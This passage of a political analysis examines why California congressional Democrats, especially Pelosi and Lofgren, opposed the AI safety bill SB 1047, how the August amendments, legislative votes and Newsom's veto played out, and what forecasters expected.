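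In Pelosi's case, the evidence concerned her household's investments. Her 2023 financial disclosure listed between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, a wide range because members of Congress report their assets in broad bands. Her husband, Paul Pelosi, bought 20,000 Nvidia shares for an estimated $2.4 million in June and July 2024, and sold Microsoft shares for an estimated $2.1 million in July.

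These holdings are a weak explanation for opposing this bill, although they gave the household an interest in the technology industry's success, and it is reasonable to object to legislators having such interests. The bill's civil penalties were small for companies worth more than a trillion dollars each. A ban on releasing an important model would have cost more, but it would have applied only if the developer had found an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The companies also took different positions. Google opposed the bill, while a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that Microsoft was officially neutral and preferred a national law.

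Pelosi's personal ties may have mattered more than her household's shares. Politico (2024) reported in October that she had a long and close relationship with Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who lobbied hard against the bill. A trusted friend can get a politician's attention more easily than a possible small change in a share price. But Conway had also backed Wiener's campaigns, so ties to him did not always lead politicians to oppose AI regulation. Astral Codex Ten called Pelosi's local ties and her investor friends and donors the "boring explanation" for her statement, and this explanation needs the fewest assumptions.

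### The contest for Pelosi's seat

The more dramatic explanation is that Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener as a rival to her daughter. Pelosi was 84 in August 2024, and Wiener was known to want her seat when she left. Many people in San Francisco politics expected her daughter Christine, a Democratic Party organiser, to want it too. KQED credited Politico with first reporting a link between this possible contest and SB 1047, and by 26 August Fortune (2024) had mentioned the contest in its coverage of the bill.

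After the veto, Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* said Nancy Pelosi's intervention was widely seen as an attempt to undercut Wiener before a "succession battle" with her daughter Christine. Two days later, Politico's newsletter attributed this theory only to "some Wiener backers" who thought her opposition was a "proxy fight". Christine Pelosi declined to tell Politico whether she was considering a run.

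The theory would explain why Pelosi broke with a long-standing habit. She had supported Wiener's net neutrality bill in 2018, but by 2024 he was a likely opponent of her daughter. Defeating his best-known bill would deny him an achievement to campaign on, and a prolonged fight with the technology industry could drive away donors. Politico noted that Conway might stop supporting Wiener because of the dispute and that angry investors could easily put millions of dollars into a House race.

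Pelosi said on KQED's Forum programme on 29 August 2024 that her view of the bill had "nothing to do with elections", and said of Politico, "They don't know what they're talking about". KQED also quoted her as saying that she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious". Her denial is weak evidence either way, since she would have made it whether or not it was true.

The better reason to doubt the theory is that it came mostly from Wiener's supporters, who had just lost and had reason to think badly of Pelosi. Astral Codex Ten, which wrote of a "shadow campaign" against Wiener, relied on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. None of these accounts quoted anyone who had heard Pelosi connect the bill with her daughter's prospects, or cited a message in which she did.

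It is also unclear whether Pelosi's statement would have hurt Wiener much. He had already angered the investors by writing the bill, and her opposition could add little to their anger. A Democrat running in San Francisco could also benefit from a fight with technology billionaires. Jane Kim, who narrowly lost the 2016 state Senate race to Wiener, told Politico that his willingness to make enemies was "a strength for him as an elected leader". But the theory about Pelosi's motive could still be right if she merely thought that opposing the bill would help, and she risked very little by making the statement.

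### What the 2026 election added

Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in autumn 2025, two weeks before she announced her retirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi's Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025). On 10 November, Christine Pelosi ended speculation that she would run against him to succeed her mother. She chose instead to run for the state Senate seat that Wiener held, and The Daily Signal quoted her as preferring the idea "of forging my own path".

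Nancy Pelosi at first said she did not plan to endorse anyone in the race to succeed her. In spring 2026 she began appearing at events with Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and in May she endorsed her, saying Chan "stands above" the other candidates. NOTUS's *As Pelosi Retires From Congress, Scott Wiener and Connie Chan Advance* (2026) reported that both candidates got through the June primary. On primary night, with about half the votes counted, Wiener had 41 percent and Chan 29 percent, according to SFist. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported that Wiener beat Chan in November.

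Some of this supports the succession theory by confirming that the rivalry was real and that Pelosi did not want Wiener to replace her. Wiener told Dovere that their relationship had started out strong but had become "a little bit strained". Dovere linked the strain to Wiener making clear that he would run before Pelosi had announced her retirement, and that he would not step aside for Christine. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that her daughter's prospects affected how Pelosi felt about Wiener. However, it came from Wiener, her opponent, and does not show whether she already felt that way in August 2024.

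In *Nancy Pelosi stoops to conquer*, the columnist C.W. Nevius argued that Wiener's entry had made Christine Pelosi's chances "evaporate". He attributed this to Wiener's deep connections in the district, where Wiener had held local or state office since 2011. If Nevius was right, Wiener was the main obstacle to Christine Pelosi succeeding her mother, as the theory assumes. But her decision to run for another office does not show what her mother had been trying to do fifteen months earlier.

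Nancy Pelosi's endorsement of Chan is weaker evidence than it looks. Christine Pelosi had left the race six months earlier, so defeating Wiener could no longer give her the seat. Her mother also had other reasons to prefer Chan. An ally told Dovere that Nancy Pelosi was very conscious of how many prominent women San Francisco had lost from public office, and that she saw Chan as a similar kind of politician. A Hoover Institution commentary (2026) attributed her hostility to Wiener partly to her reported wish for a woman successor and partly to his early announcement. Senator Adam Schiff, a close Pelosi ally, also backed Chan.

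The dispute over SB 1047 may itself have damaged Pelosi's relationship with Wiener. She had publicly called his most important bill "ill-informed", and each had reason to resent the other afterwards. If so, her endorsement of Chan was partly a result of the dispute, and using it to explain the dispute would reverse cause and effect.

Wiener's relations with Pelosi improved after the election, at least by his account. The San Francisco Focal's *Scott Wiener* (2026) reported that they met for about an hour in her Capitol Hill office, and that he called it "a really good meeting". He praised her and promised to protect several of her local projects. As an incoming congressman, he had reason to be polite, so the meeting is weak evidence of her motives in 2024.

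### The members who stayed out

Most of California's House Democrats did not join the campaign, so comparing some of them with the nine who did helps test the explanations for why the nine got involved.

Ted Lieu of Los Angeles is the most interesting of the members who signed none of the five documents. He co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, whose work Pelosi cited in her statement as proof that Congress was taking the subject seriously. Sara Jacobs of San Diego, another member of the task force, did not sign either. Nor did Kevin Mullin, though his seat on the Science Committee and his district, which covered part of the San Francisco Peninsula next to Eshoo's, might have led him to join Lofgren.

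Doris Matsui, who served on the Energy and Commerce Committee with four of the signers, also did not intervene. She later led the letters against federal preemption.

California's senators at the time, Alex Padilla and Laphonza Butler, did not sign any of the documents. Their absence is less informative because Lofgren's letter to Newsom came jointly from House members.

Members who did not sign did not necessarily support the bill. Lieu may have agreed with Lofgren but thought the co-chair of a bipartisan group should keep out of a state dispute. Others may have had no strong opinion or may not have been asked to sign. But their absence shows that neither expertise in AI nor a district near Silicon Valley was enough to make a member intervene.

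| Explanation | Whom it fits best | Whom it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction and committee work | Lofgren and Eshoo; to some extent Bera, a task force member | Lieu, Jacobs and Mullin, who had similar roles and did not sign |
| Industry in the district | Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and Pelosi | The five signers from elsewhere; Mullin, who did not sign |
| Donations and personal ties | Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and Pelosi, about whom Lovely published figures | Unknown for the rest without comparable figures |
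| Succession to Pelosi's seat | Pelosi | The eight members who wrote to Newsom |

The five signers from outside the Bay Area are the hardest to explain. Four of them served with Eshoo on a committee or the AI task force. They may have trusted colleagues who knew the subject and asked for their support. Many congressional letters get their signatures this way. This would explain why the list included members from San Diego and the Los Angeles harbour but not every member who worked on AI.

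The succession theory does not explain what the other eight members did. Lofgren wrote to Wiener nine days before Pelosi's statement, and all eight had written to Newsom before Pelosi said anything publicly. Nobody has produced evidence that she privately organised their opposition to help her daughter.

### Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi

Conviction and committee work best explain Lofgren's involvement. She started the campaign, signed more of the documents than anyone else, and has kept broadly the same position since. The companies in her district gave her another reason to act. Decades of contact with the industry may have shaped which arguments convinced her, but her behaviour makes sense without supposing that a donor or her daughter's employer directed it.

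Khanna fits the constituency explanation better. He had no leading role on the House's main AI committees, and he joined the opposition six days after Lofgren, who represented the neighbouring district. Politico noted that both represented parts of Silicon Valley and had "substantial ties" to the industry. Khanna also gave the same warnings about innovation as local companies.

However, he still represented a Silicon Valley district and had the same donation history in 2026, when he proposed a federal licensing agency, a far stricter measure than SB 1047. Any influence the local industry had on him in 2024 therefore did not permanently determine his views. He may have changed his mind as the models became more dangerous.

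Pelosi's district and her trust in Lofgren and Eshoo are enough to explain why she disliked the bill. They explain less well why she spoke out, since eight colleagues had already asked Newsom for a veto and she had apparently never opposed a Democrat's state bill before. She may have spoken out because of her rivalry with Wiener. She may also have done so because much of the industry was in her city, where a former Speaker's silence might have looked like support for the bill. The rivalry probably made it easier for her to criticise Wiener, but there is too little evidence to say that it was why she did so.

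## The appeal to the Assembly after the bill was amended

On 15 August 2024, eight House Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The Assembly Appropriations Committee heavily amended the bill and passed it 11 to 3 the same day, so the eight had objected to the earlier version. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo told Speaker Rivas that the amended version was still not good enough.

### What changed on 15 August

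Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, summarised the changes. These were the ones that bore on the members' objections:

- Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator, and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency.
- Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier drafts had asked for "reasonable assurance".
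- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- The bill gained its $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, above which the company that adapted a model could take on a developer's duties. No state agency could change the figure.
- Developers had to record their specific tests before releasing a model, and no longer before training it.
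- The bill stopped naming a full shutdown or deletion of a model among the remedies a court could order.

The members probably had little to do with these changes. Their eight-member letter came too late to shape them, since the committee voted the same day. Lofgren's letter to Wiener had arrived eight days earlier and may have added to the pressure on him. But Calvin credited talks with industry, academic and open-source groups, and Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* reports that Wiener worked on amendments with the AI company Anthropic. Wiener also removed the threat of perjury charges, which Andreessen Horowitz, but not Lofgren, had complained about.

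### What Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas

Lofgren and Eshoo began by thanking Wiener and the Assembly for adding "flexibility and clarity", and later wrote of "great improvements". The only improvement they named was the new duty to report publicly, which they thought would reveal more about the true risks of advanced models. That duty arose partly because the amended bill no longer created the Frontier Model Division, the regulator to which developers would have sent their safety protocols and audit reports. Wiener instead required developers to publish redacted copies and give them to the Attorney General.

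Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" remained, and that they saw no clear public benefit to weigh against the risk to California's innovation economy. They did not discuss the change to "reasonable care", the narrower penalties, the $10 million threshold or the removal of the regulator.

They may have written part of the letter in a hurry. It is dated Monday 19 August but describes the Assembly's improvements as made "yesterday", although the committee had voted the previous Thursday. They most likely drafted that passage on the Friday. The Assembly did not formally amend the text until the Monday, so they may have been working from summaries such as Calvin's.

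The staff memo attached to the letter might explain in more detail which changes the committee's staff considered and why those changes fell short, but it does not appear to be public. The committee's posted copy of the letter ends at the signatures, and House Science Committee Democrats did not list the memo in their release on the veto.

### Whether the amendments met the objections

The amendments addressed the complaint about immature tests more than any other, since a developer no longer had to give assurance based on them. The new timing also helped, because developers often cannot know which tests a model will need until they have started training it. A company that chose a poor test without endangering anyone no longer risked a fine, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to order it to comply.

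Lofgren and Eshoo replied that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were still "significantly underdeveloped", and that researchers disagreed even about the field's definitions. They were right, but this was a weaker objection to the amended bill than to the original. They did not raise their strongest remaining objection, which was that the amendments replaced the Frontier Model Division's planned guidance for auditors with binding rules, and so made the bill depend more on standards that did not yet exist.

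Wiener's amendments gave more protection to people who adapt open-weight models than to people who release them. The $10 million threshold gave start-ups certainty, but the original developer still had to consider cheap modifications. Another amendment clarified that developers were liable only for harms their models caused or materially enabled. These changes weakened Lofgren's objection about liability but did not remove it, and she and Eshoo repeated that the bill would push developers towards closed models.

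They warned that large companies could influence their regulators and asked legislators to find ways for small firms "to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms".

Dropping the Frontier Model Division removed one body that the companies might have captured, but the Government Operations Agency and an enlarged Board of Frontier Models would still have made important decisions. The request about small firms is harder to understand, since almost none of them had any duties under the bill. If Wiener had extended the duties to them, he would have added the burdens on start-ups that the bill's other critics feared.

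The amendments did not address the complaint that the bill ignored present harms. Lofgren and Eshoo cited scams and nonconsensual pornography as misuse that had already happened, and said they would support a "more thoughtful, targeted approach". Wiener could not have satisfied them without writing a different bill, and no amendment could have answered their claim that California should defer to Congress.

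The kill switch, by contrast, does not appear in their letter. Wiener had told Lofgren on 11 August that she had misread the shutdown requirement, and the amendments then removed shutdown from the list of court remedies but kept the requirement. Wiener's reply, the amendments or a lack of space could explain the omission.

The amendments substantially weakened two of the members' objections, about testing and liability. Lofgren and Eshoo could reasonably have said that this was not enough, but they would have been more persuasive if they had explained why. By 19 August their opposition rested largely on objections that Wiener could not have resolved by amending the bill, so another round of changes probably would not have won them over. The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August, and Lofgren and Eshoo issued no further letter about it.

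### Lofgren's approaches to state legislators

Before a key vote, Lofgren also "personally reached out to other lawmakers" and urged them to reject the bill, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. The article does not name the lawmakers or identify the vote, so readers cannot tell from it whether those lawmakers rejected the bill.

Rivas is the exception because her letter to him is public. Both were Democrats, and they shared some constituents because his Assembly district overlapped with her congressional district. As Speaker, he had more influence over the bill than anyone else in the Assembly. He let the bill come to a vote and voted for it.

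Other opponents also presented the congressional Democrats' views to state legislators. On 23 August, five days before the Assembly voted, an industry coalition sent Assembly members a letter, posted by CCIA (2024). The coalition argued that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill and quoted Pelosi as evidence that Congress was already acting on AI. She had issued her statement on 16 August, the day after the committee vote, and the coalition was now using it against the amended text.

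### The votes

| Date (2024) | Chamber | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The official Assembly vote on SB 1047 was 48 to 16. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the members on each side by name. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the vote as 49 to 15. The journal records changed votes on several other bills that day but none on SB 1047, so the press release was probably wrong. The office's next release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9, while the official count in favour was 30. A senator may have added a vote after the office wrote the release.

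A California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, so the number of votes in favour is the best measure of support. CalChamber (2024) explains in its annual voting record that a legislator who does not want to vote against a colleague can abstain, which hinders a bill as much as voting no.

The bill lost only two votes in the Senate over a summer that included all five of the members' documents and a large industry campaign. That is a fairer test of how support changed than comparing the Senate's vote in May, when 80 percent of its seats backed the bill, with the Assembly's in August, when 60 percent did, because the two chambers have different members.

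The bill lost less support in the Senate than the rise in noes from one to nine suggests. In May, only Shannon Grove, a Republican, had voted against it, and seven senators had not voted. CalChamber lists six of those seven as Republicans, and switching from not voting to voting no does not reduce a bill's support. But even if all seven had voted no in August, at least one senator who had supported the bill in May must have opposed it.

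In the Assembly, 46 Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted against it. Another seven Democrats answered the roll call that morning but did not vote on the bill, and two more were absent because of illness.

Four of the seven Democrats who voted no came from places that signers of the letter to Newsom also represented, at least in part:

- Evan Low, from Khanna's part of Silicon Valley
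- Luz Rivas, from Cárdenas's part of the San Fernando Valley
- Avelino Valencia of Anaheim, where Correa was the congressman
- Kevin McCarty of Sacramento, part of which was in Bera's district.

Low was also running for the House seat that Eshoo was giving up, and Rivas for the one Cárdenas was leaving. Both had reason to care what senior House Democrats and technology donors thought, and Low already represented the industry's employees and executives.

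The other three, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Jasmeet Bains, came from elsewhere. By the California Chamber of Commerce's count, Irwin and Bains had sided with it more often than most Assembly Democrats that year, so their votes need no special explanation.

The pattern is weaker in the places where the members' campaign was strongest. San Francisco's two Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for the bill despite Pelosi's statement. So did Ash Kalra of San Jose, Lofgren's city, and Marc Berman, who, like Eshoo, represented Palo Alto. If the members had strong influence over their local colleagues, we would expect these four to have been among the first to defect.

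SB 399, another bill from the same session, gives some idea of a normal result. It stopped employers from forcing workers to attend meetings about politics, religion or unions. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it as well as SB 1047, but the nine members' August documents did not address it. The Assembly passed SB 399 by 51 to 17, and the Senate gave it final approval by 31 to 9. SB 1047 did only slightly worse in both chambers.

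Despite this similarity, the Assembly's 17 Republicans were enough to account for every vote against SB 399, whereas almost half the votes against SB 1047 came from Democrats. An unusual number of Democrats were uneasy about Wiener's bill. The members of Congress may have contributed to this, but so may Meta, OpenAI, the investors who opposed the bill and the lobbyists they hired. Some legislators may simply have read the bill and disliked it. Separating these influences would require a legislator to say that Lofgren had changed their mind, or a record of how legislators had planned to vote before she approached them.

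Lofgren failed to stop the bill in the Legislature. It passed the Assembly with 48 votes, seven more than the 41 it needed. The 14 Assembly Democrats who voted no or abstained mattered more to a possible veto override, which would have required 54 votes, six more than the bill received.

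## How much the intervention weighed with Governor Newsom

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about six weeks after eight members of Congress asked him to. He mentioned none of them in his veto message, so any argument that they influenced him must rely on indirect evidence, mainly the wording of that message and reporting on whom he listened to.

### Three accounts of the veto

Lovely, the journalist who examined the members' donors, gave the Democrats' intervention the most weight. He thought Pelosi's statement had probably ended the bill's chances, but he did not treat her as the only cause. He introduced his article on the veto by calling the decision "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign".

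A second account is that Newsom already disliked the bill and the members of Congress gave him political cover. A Democratic governor who vetoes a popular bill from a Democratic legislature can expect criticism from his own side, which is easier to bear if Pelosi agrees with him. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* leans toward this account, saying that the bill's opponents, including House Democrats, "found a willing partner in Newsom".

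The third account is that the members hardly mattered because Newsom was never likely to sign. The same reporters called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year". Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told them that Newsom "was unlikely to sign a bill with that much organized local opposition". But the Bay Area's members of Congress were part of that opposition, so her remark does not show that he would have vetoed the bill without them.

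These accounts disagree about what Newsom would have done if the nine members had stayed silent. If Lovely is right, he might have signed the bill. On the other two accounts he would have vetoed it anyway, and the only question is whether the members made the veto less politically damaging for him. That is much harder to establish afterwards, because the outcome would have been the same either way.

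### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto in his message to the Senate. One was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The other was that the bill took no account of how people would use a model. It would apply strict standards even to a large system that performed only "the most basic functions", but not to a small one that handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

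Neither was among the members' main complaints, and he left out several of theirs.

| The members' argument | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| The science of AI safety is too immature | Similar. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" |
| The bill neglects present harms | Partly similar. He praised other bills for "regulating specific, known risks" |
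| Liability would discourage open-weight releases | Absent |
| The shutdown requirement would deter entrepreneurs | Absent |
| Companies would leave or withhold models | Absent, though he feared "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress |
| California should defer to Congress | Rejected |

The most telling omission from Newsom's veto message is the arguments about open-weight models. Lofgren devoted her longest paragraph to them, and Roll Call reported that the eight members also emphasised them to Newsom. If the members' letter had persuaded him, his message would probably show some trace of its most developed argument. But governors do not list every consideration in a veto message, and he may have thought the subject too technical for a short explanation to legislators.

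Newsom disagreed with the members about whether California should act without Congress. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Lofgren and Eshoo had argued the opposite in their letter to Speaker Rivas, which they copied to Newsom. He may also have had OpenAI in mind, which, according to Fortune, had urged him to leave AI regulation to the federal government.

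Newsom also wrote that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He thus rejected one of Lofgren's main reasons for wanting a veto, which was that the catastrophes were hypothetical. When she praised the veto, she still wanted the federal government to handle AI.

### Dangerous small models

The argument about small models does not seem to have come from the members. Lofgren did not raise it with Wiener, and it does not appear in the published quotations from the eight-member letter. Gandhi went through that letter's claims one by one and did not respond to any such argument. Khanna was concerned, in the passages Opportunity Now reprinted, that the bill would punish entrepreneurs.

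Lofgren and Eshoo came closest when they asked that small firms be able to meet the same requirements as large ones. But they were worried about competition and did not suggest that a small firm might build something catastrophic.

Pelosi's reaction to the veto shows how little she and Newsom had coordinated their reasons. She thanked him for recognising a shared responsibility "to enable small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", though he had just faulted the bill for leaving small models alone. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, TheZvi, a supporter of the bill, pointed out the contradiction and quoted the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought California's Democrats were not trying very hard to coordinate. If Pelosi's office had helped to write the veto message, she would probably have known what was in it.

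Newsom's other reason, that the bill ignored how people use AI, has clearer precedents among the bill's other opponents. According to the joint veto request that NetChoice published, the bill's "fundamental problem" was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that regulating the technology instead of its harmful applications was a fundamental mistake. Newsom could have reached the same view on his own, but if he got it from someone else, these are likelier sources than the members' letters.

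Many people doubted that Newsom believed his own argument about small models. Astral Codex Ten noted that opponents had wanted guarantees that the bill would spare small developers and that supporters had gladly given them, so neither side was asking for a broader bill. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom TheZvi quoted, asked whether a single person in California thought this argument was the real reason. TheZvi added that Newsom had recently warned of the bill's "chilling effect" on the small developers he now wanted to regulate. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

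Ashwinee Panda, another commentator quoted by TheZvi, called Newsom's point prescient because developers were learning to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one by distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs. A threshold based on training cost could miss these small models. That is a reason to add them to the bill later, but it does not explain why California would be safer with no rules for large models in the meantime.

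If the small-model argument was a pretext, its absence from the members' letters is weaker evidence that the members didn't influence Newsom, because they could still have influenced his actual reason.

### The words they shared

In a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same phrase to describe the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body within NIST, was developing.

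Lofgren had addressed that letter to Wiener, but the phrase probably also reached Newsom's office directly. In the same sentence, she had warned of "unnecessary risks for both the public and California's economy". The eight members who wrote to Newsom warned in similar words of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as quoted by Roll Call. Since they reused the end of Lofgren's sentence, they may well have reused the phrase at its beginning.

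Newsom's message and one of the members' letters share the same eight words, probably not by chance. Most likely, someone on Newsom's staff had the letter, or a document that quoted it, while drafting the message. Both writers could also have taken the phrase from a federal agency's description of its work.

Even if Newsom's staff copied the phrase directly, that would show only that they had read a letter sent to their office. Staff preparing a veto need respectable language to justify it, and a letter from a senior House Democrat is a good source. They could have taken the phrase after Newsom had already decided for other reasons.

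The other similarities in wording are much weaker. Lofgren, the eight members and Newsom all used the word "infancy", a stock term for anything new. The members applied it to the science of AI safety, while Newsom applied it to AI as a whole. CalChamber (2024) used it on the day of the veto to describe the work of regulating AI.

"Well-intentioned" is even less distinctive, because people in politics usually begin an attack on a colleague's bill that way. Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", and Newsom called it "well-intentioned" before explaining what was wrong with it. The trade associations' *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (SIIA, 2024) also opened its case with "While well intentioned".

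Newsom's and the members' views were more alike on what California should do instead. Both contrasted SB 1047 with bills on current problems that they considered better supported by evidence. Lofgren had listed misinformation, deepfakes and the displacement of workers among the neglected harms, and Newsom mentioned all three when he praised the Legislature's other AI bills. This is the best evidence in the message that he agreed with the members, but it does not show that they convinced him.

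### Fei-Fei Li's place in both camps

Newsom and the members also shared an adviser, Li. She had talked with Newsom on stage at a state summit on generative AI in 2024, before the members wrote their letters. Industry Insider's *AI Summit* describes the academic speakers as stopping short of "doom and gloom scenarios". Newsom asked during the summit, "How the hell do we stay on top of this?" Li later opposed the bill publicly, and both the eight-member letter and Pelosi's statement cited her article.

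Newsom's text may resemble the members' letters because both drew on Li, not because the letters influenced him. If he and the members had each listened to her and never read one another, their texts would still share a preference for addressing present harms and a worry about innovation. The members' citations document her influence on them, but her influence on Newsom is only likely.

Newsom certainly trusted Li. On the day of the veto, he announced that she would help lead the state's work on guardrails for AI, together with Cuéllar and Chayes. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also records his order that state agencies expand their assessment of risks from potential catastrophes.

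The bill's supporters objected to Li's appointment. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, which had backed the bill, told Politico that it was ironic to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of safety guardrails, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to design the guardrails "without involving the experts who are building in AI". She added that if a start-up founder had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of the big technology companies, who had always had the most influence.

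Olle's prediction turned out to be wrong, since the group's recommendations later became the basis of SB 53. But the announcement bears on the theory of political cover. If Newsom felt exposed and wanted support from respected people, he chose three academics and left the congressional Democrats out of his message. He still benefited from their opposition because reporters mentioned it. The Los Angeles Times report on the day of the veto listed Pelosi and other Democratic members of Congress among the bill's opponents, alongside Meta and OpenAI, so readers could see that some in Newsom's own party, and not only technology companies, had opposed the bill.

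### Access to the governor

The members could also reach Newsom in private. Politico described Pelosi as close to him, and she praised the veto on X less than an hour after he issued it. A photograph in Roll Call shows Lofgren sitting with him at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after she and seven colleagues asked him to veto the bill. She could have discussed it with him there, but the photograph is not evidence that she did.

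KQED provides better evidence. It reported that local members of Congress were among those who lobbied Newsom's office during the month he had to decide, so the members' campaign continued after the five August documents. KQED also listed industry insiders on both sides and Hollywood, where more than a hundred actors and directors had asked Newsom to sign. It did not identify the members of Congress or describe what they said.

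Newsom suggested that a private conversation could decide whether he signed the bill. In September he told an interviewer that SB 1047 was an unusual bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He also recalled standing backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over the bill in front of him, and wondering "Should I sign it, or should I not?"

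If he meant this literally, Pelosi could have settled the matter with a phone call that left no public trace, but so could many other people. Newsom also had good reason to sound undecided, since both sides would keep courting him and neither would feel ignored. Nobody has published a list of the calls he took that month, which would be better evidence than any comparison of texts. Without one, his remark makes it harder to accept that he was never going to sign, but it doesn't show that a member of Congress was the last person on the phone.

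Wiener at least behaved as if Newsom was open to persuasion. He told KQED that he had changed the bill in large part to improve its chances with legislators and the governor, because the state faced a huge budget deficit and a new regulator would have cost money. He said he expected Newsom to give the bill "a fair shake". A senator awaiting the governor's decision would hardly say anything else in public, but the amendments were concessions, and he would have had less reason to make them if he had thought a veto inevitable.

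### Other pressures on Newsom

Some of the others pressing for a veto had stronger claims on Newsom than the members did. Ron Conway, the investor close to Pelosi, was also an ally of Newsom. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped rally the technology industry behind him and gave $200,000 to the campaign against the recall, according to Astral Codex Ten. Astral Codex Ten considered Conway a likely candidate for the person to whom Newsom owed the most favours.

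Conway is friends with both Pelosi and Newsom, so his influence on Newsom is hard to separate from hers. He might have persuaded Newsom directly, or persuaded Pelosi, who then persuaded Newsom, or found that both already agreed with him. In all three cases, an observer would see Conway lobby, Pelosi object and Newsom veto the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom, Transformer reported. Other opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some led by people with ties to him. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying state officials in the first half of 2024, although the Los Angeles Times noted that that sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047.

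Newsom's ties to the technology industry went back decades. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the recall. Lorena Gonzalez, leader of the California Labor Federation, called him "enamored" with technology.

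Like any California governor, Newsom also had a budgetary reason to protect the technology industry. The state relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and Politico linked the sector's booms and busts to the state's recent swing from a large surplus to a deficit. National ambition may have mattered too. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, said that having angered many technology donors would be frightening for anyone considering a presidential campaign. Her explanation fits Newsom's veto, but she was describing his likely incentives, not reporting anything he had told her.

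Newsom's own opinions may be enough to explain his veto. He entered politics partly out of irritation with a San Francisco rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. His 2013 book *Citizenville* criticises governments for adopting technology too slowly. In September 2024 he told Benioff that California dominated AI and that signing "the wrong bills" over a few years could seriously damage its competitiveness. He regularly warned against excessive regulation, both before and after the members wrote to him.

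In 2023 Newsom vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill requiring a human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Legislators tried again in 2024, and he announced a second veto the day before he rejected SB 1047. None of the members' August documents concerned trucks. So even without the kind of intervention he received on SB 1047, Newsom was willing to veto a technology bill that had strong union support.

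Newsom did not always side with the industry, however. That same year he signed a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which also opposed SB 1047. Industry opposition alone was clearly not enough to get a veto from him. The intervention by members of Congress was one of many differences between the two bills. Newsom, who has four children, may have felt differently about children's phones than about the training of advanced models, and the social media bill did not threaten a new industry that he wanted California to lead.

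Conway, the state budget and Newsom's own convictions were probably enough to make a veto likely. Congressional Democrats' support for a veto had a smaller effect. Most Californians who had an opinion favoured the bill, and its supporters were ready to accuse Newsom of giving in to billionaires. He could expect that charge to hurt him less because prominent Democrats had publicly argued against the bill.

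### What forecasters expected

Forecasts made while the bill was pending are useful because they are free of hindsight. In the second half of August, before the final votes, users of the forecasting site Manifold gave SB 1047 a 39 percent chance of becoming law (191 participants) and a 69 percent chance of reaching Newsom (only 32 participants). Users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, gave it a 40 percent chance of becoming law.

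The two Manifold figures together imply what its users thought Newsom would do. To become law, the bill first had to reach him, and he then had to sign it or let it take effect. The chance of both events is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second once the first has happened. So:

- Chance that the bill becomes law if it reaches Newsom: 0.39 ÷ 0.69 = about 0.57, or 57 percent
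- Chance that it does not: 1 − 0.57 = about 0.43, or 43 percent.

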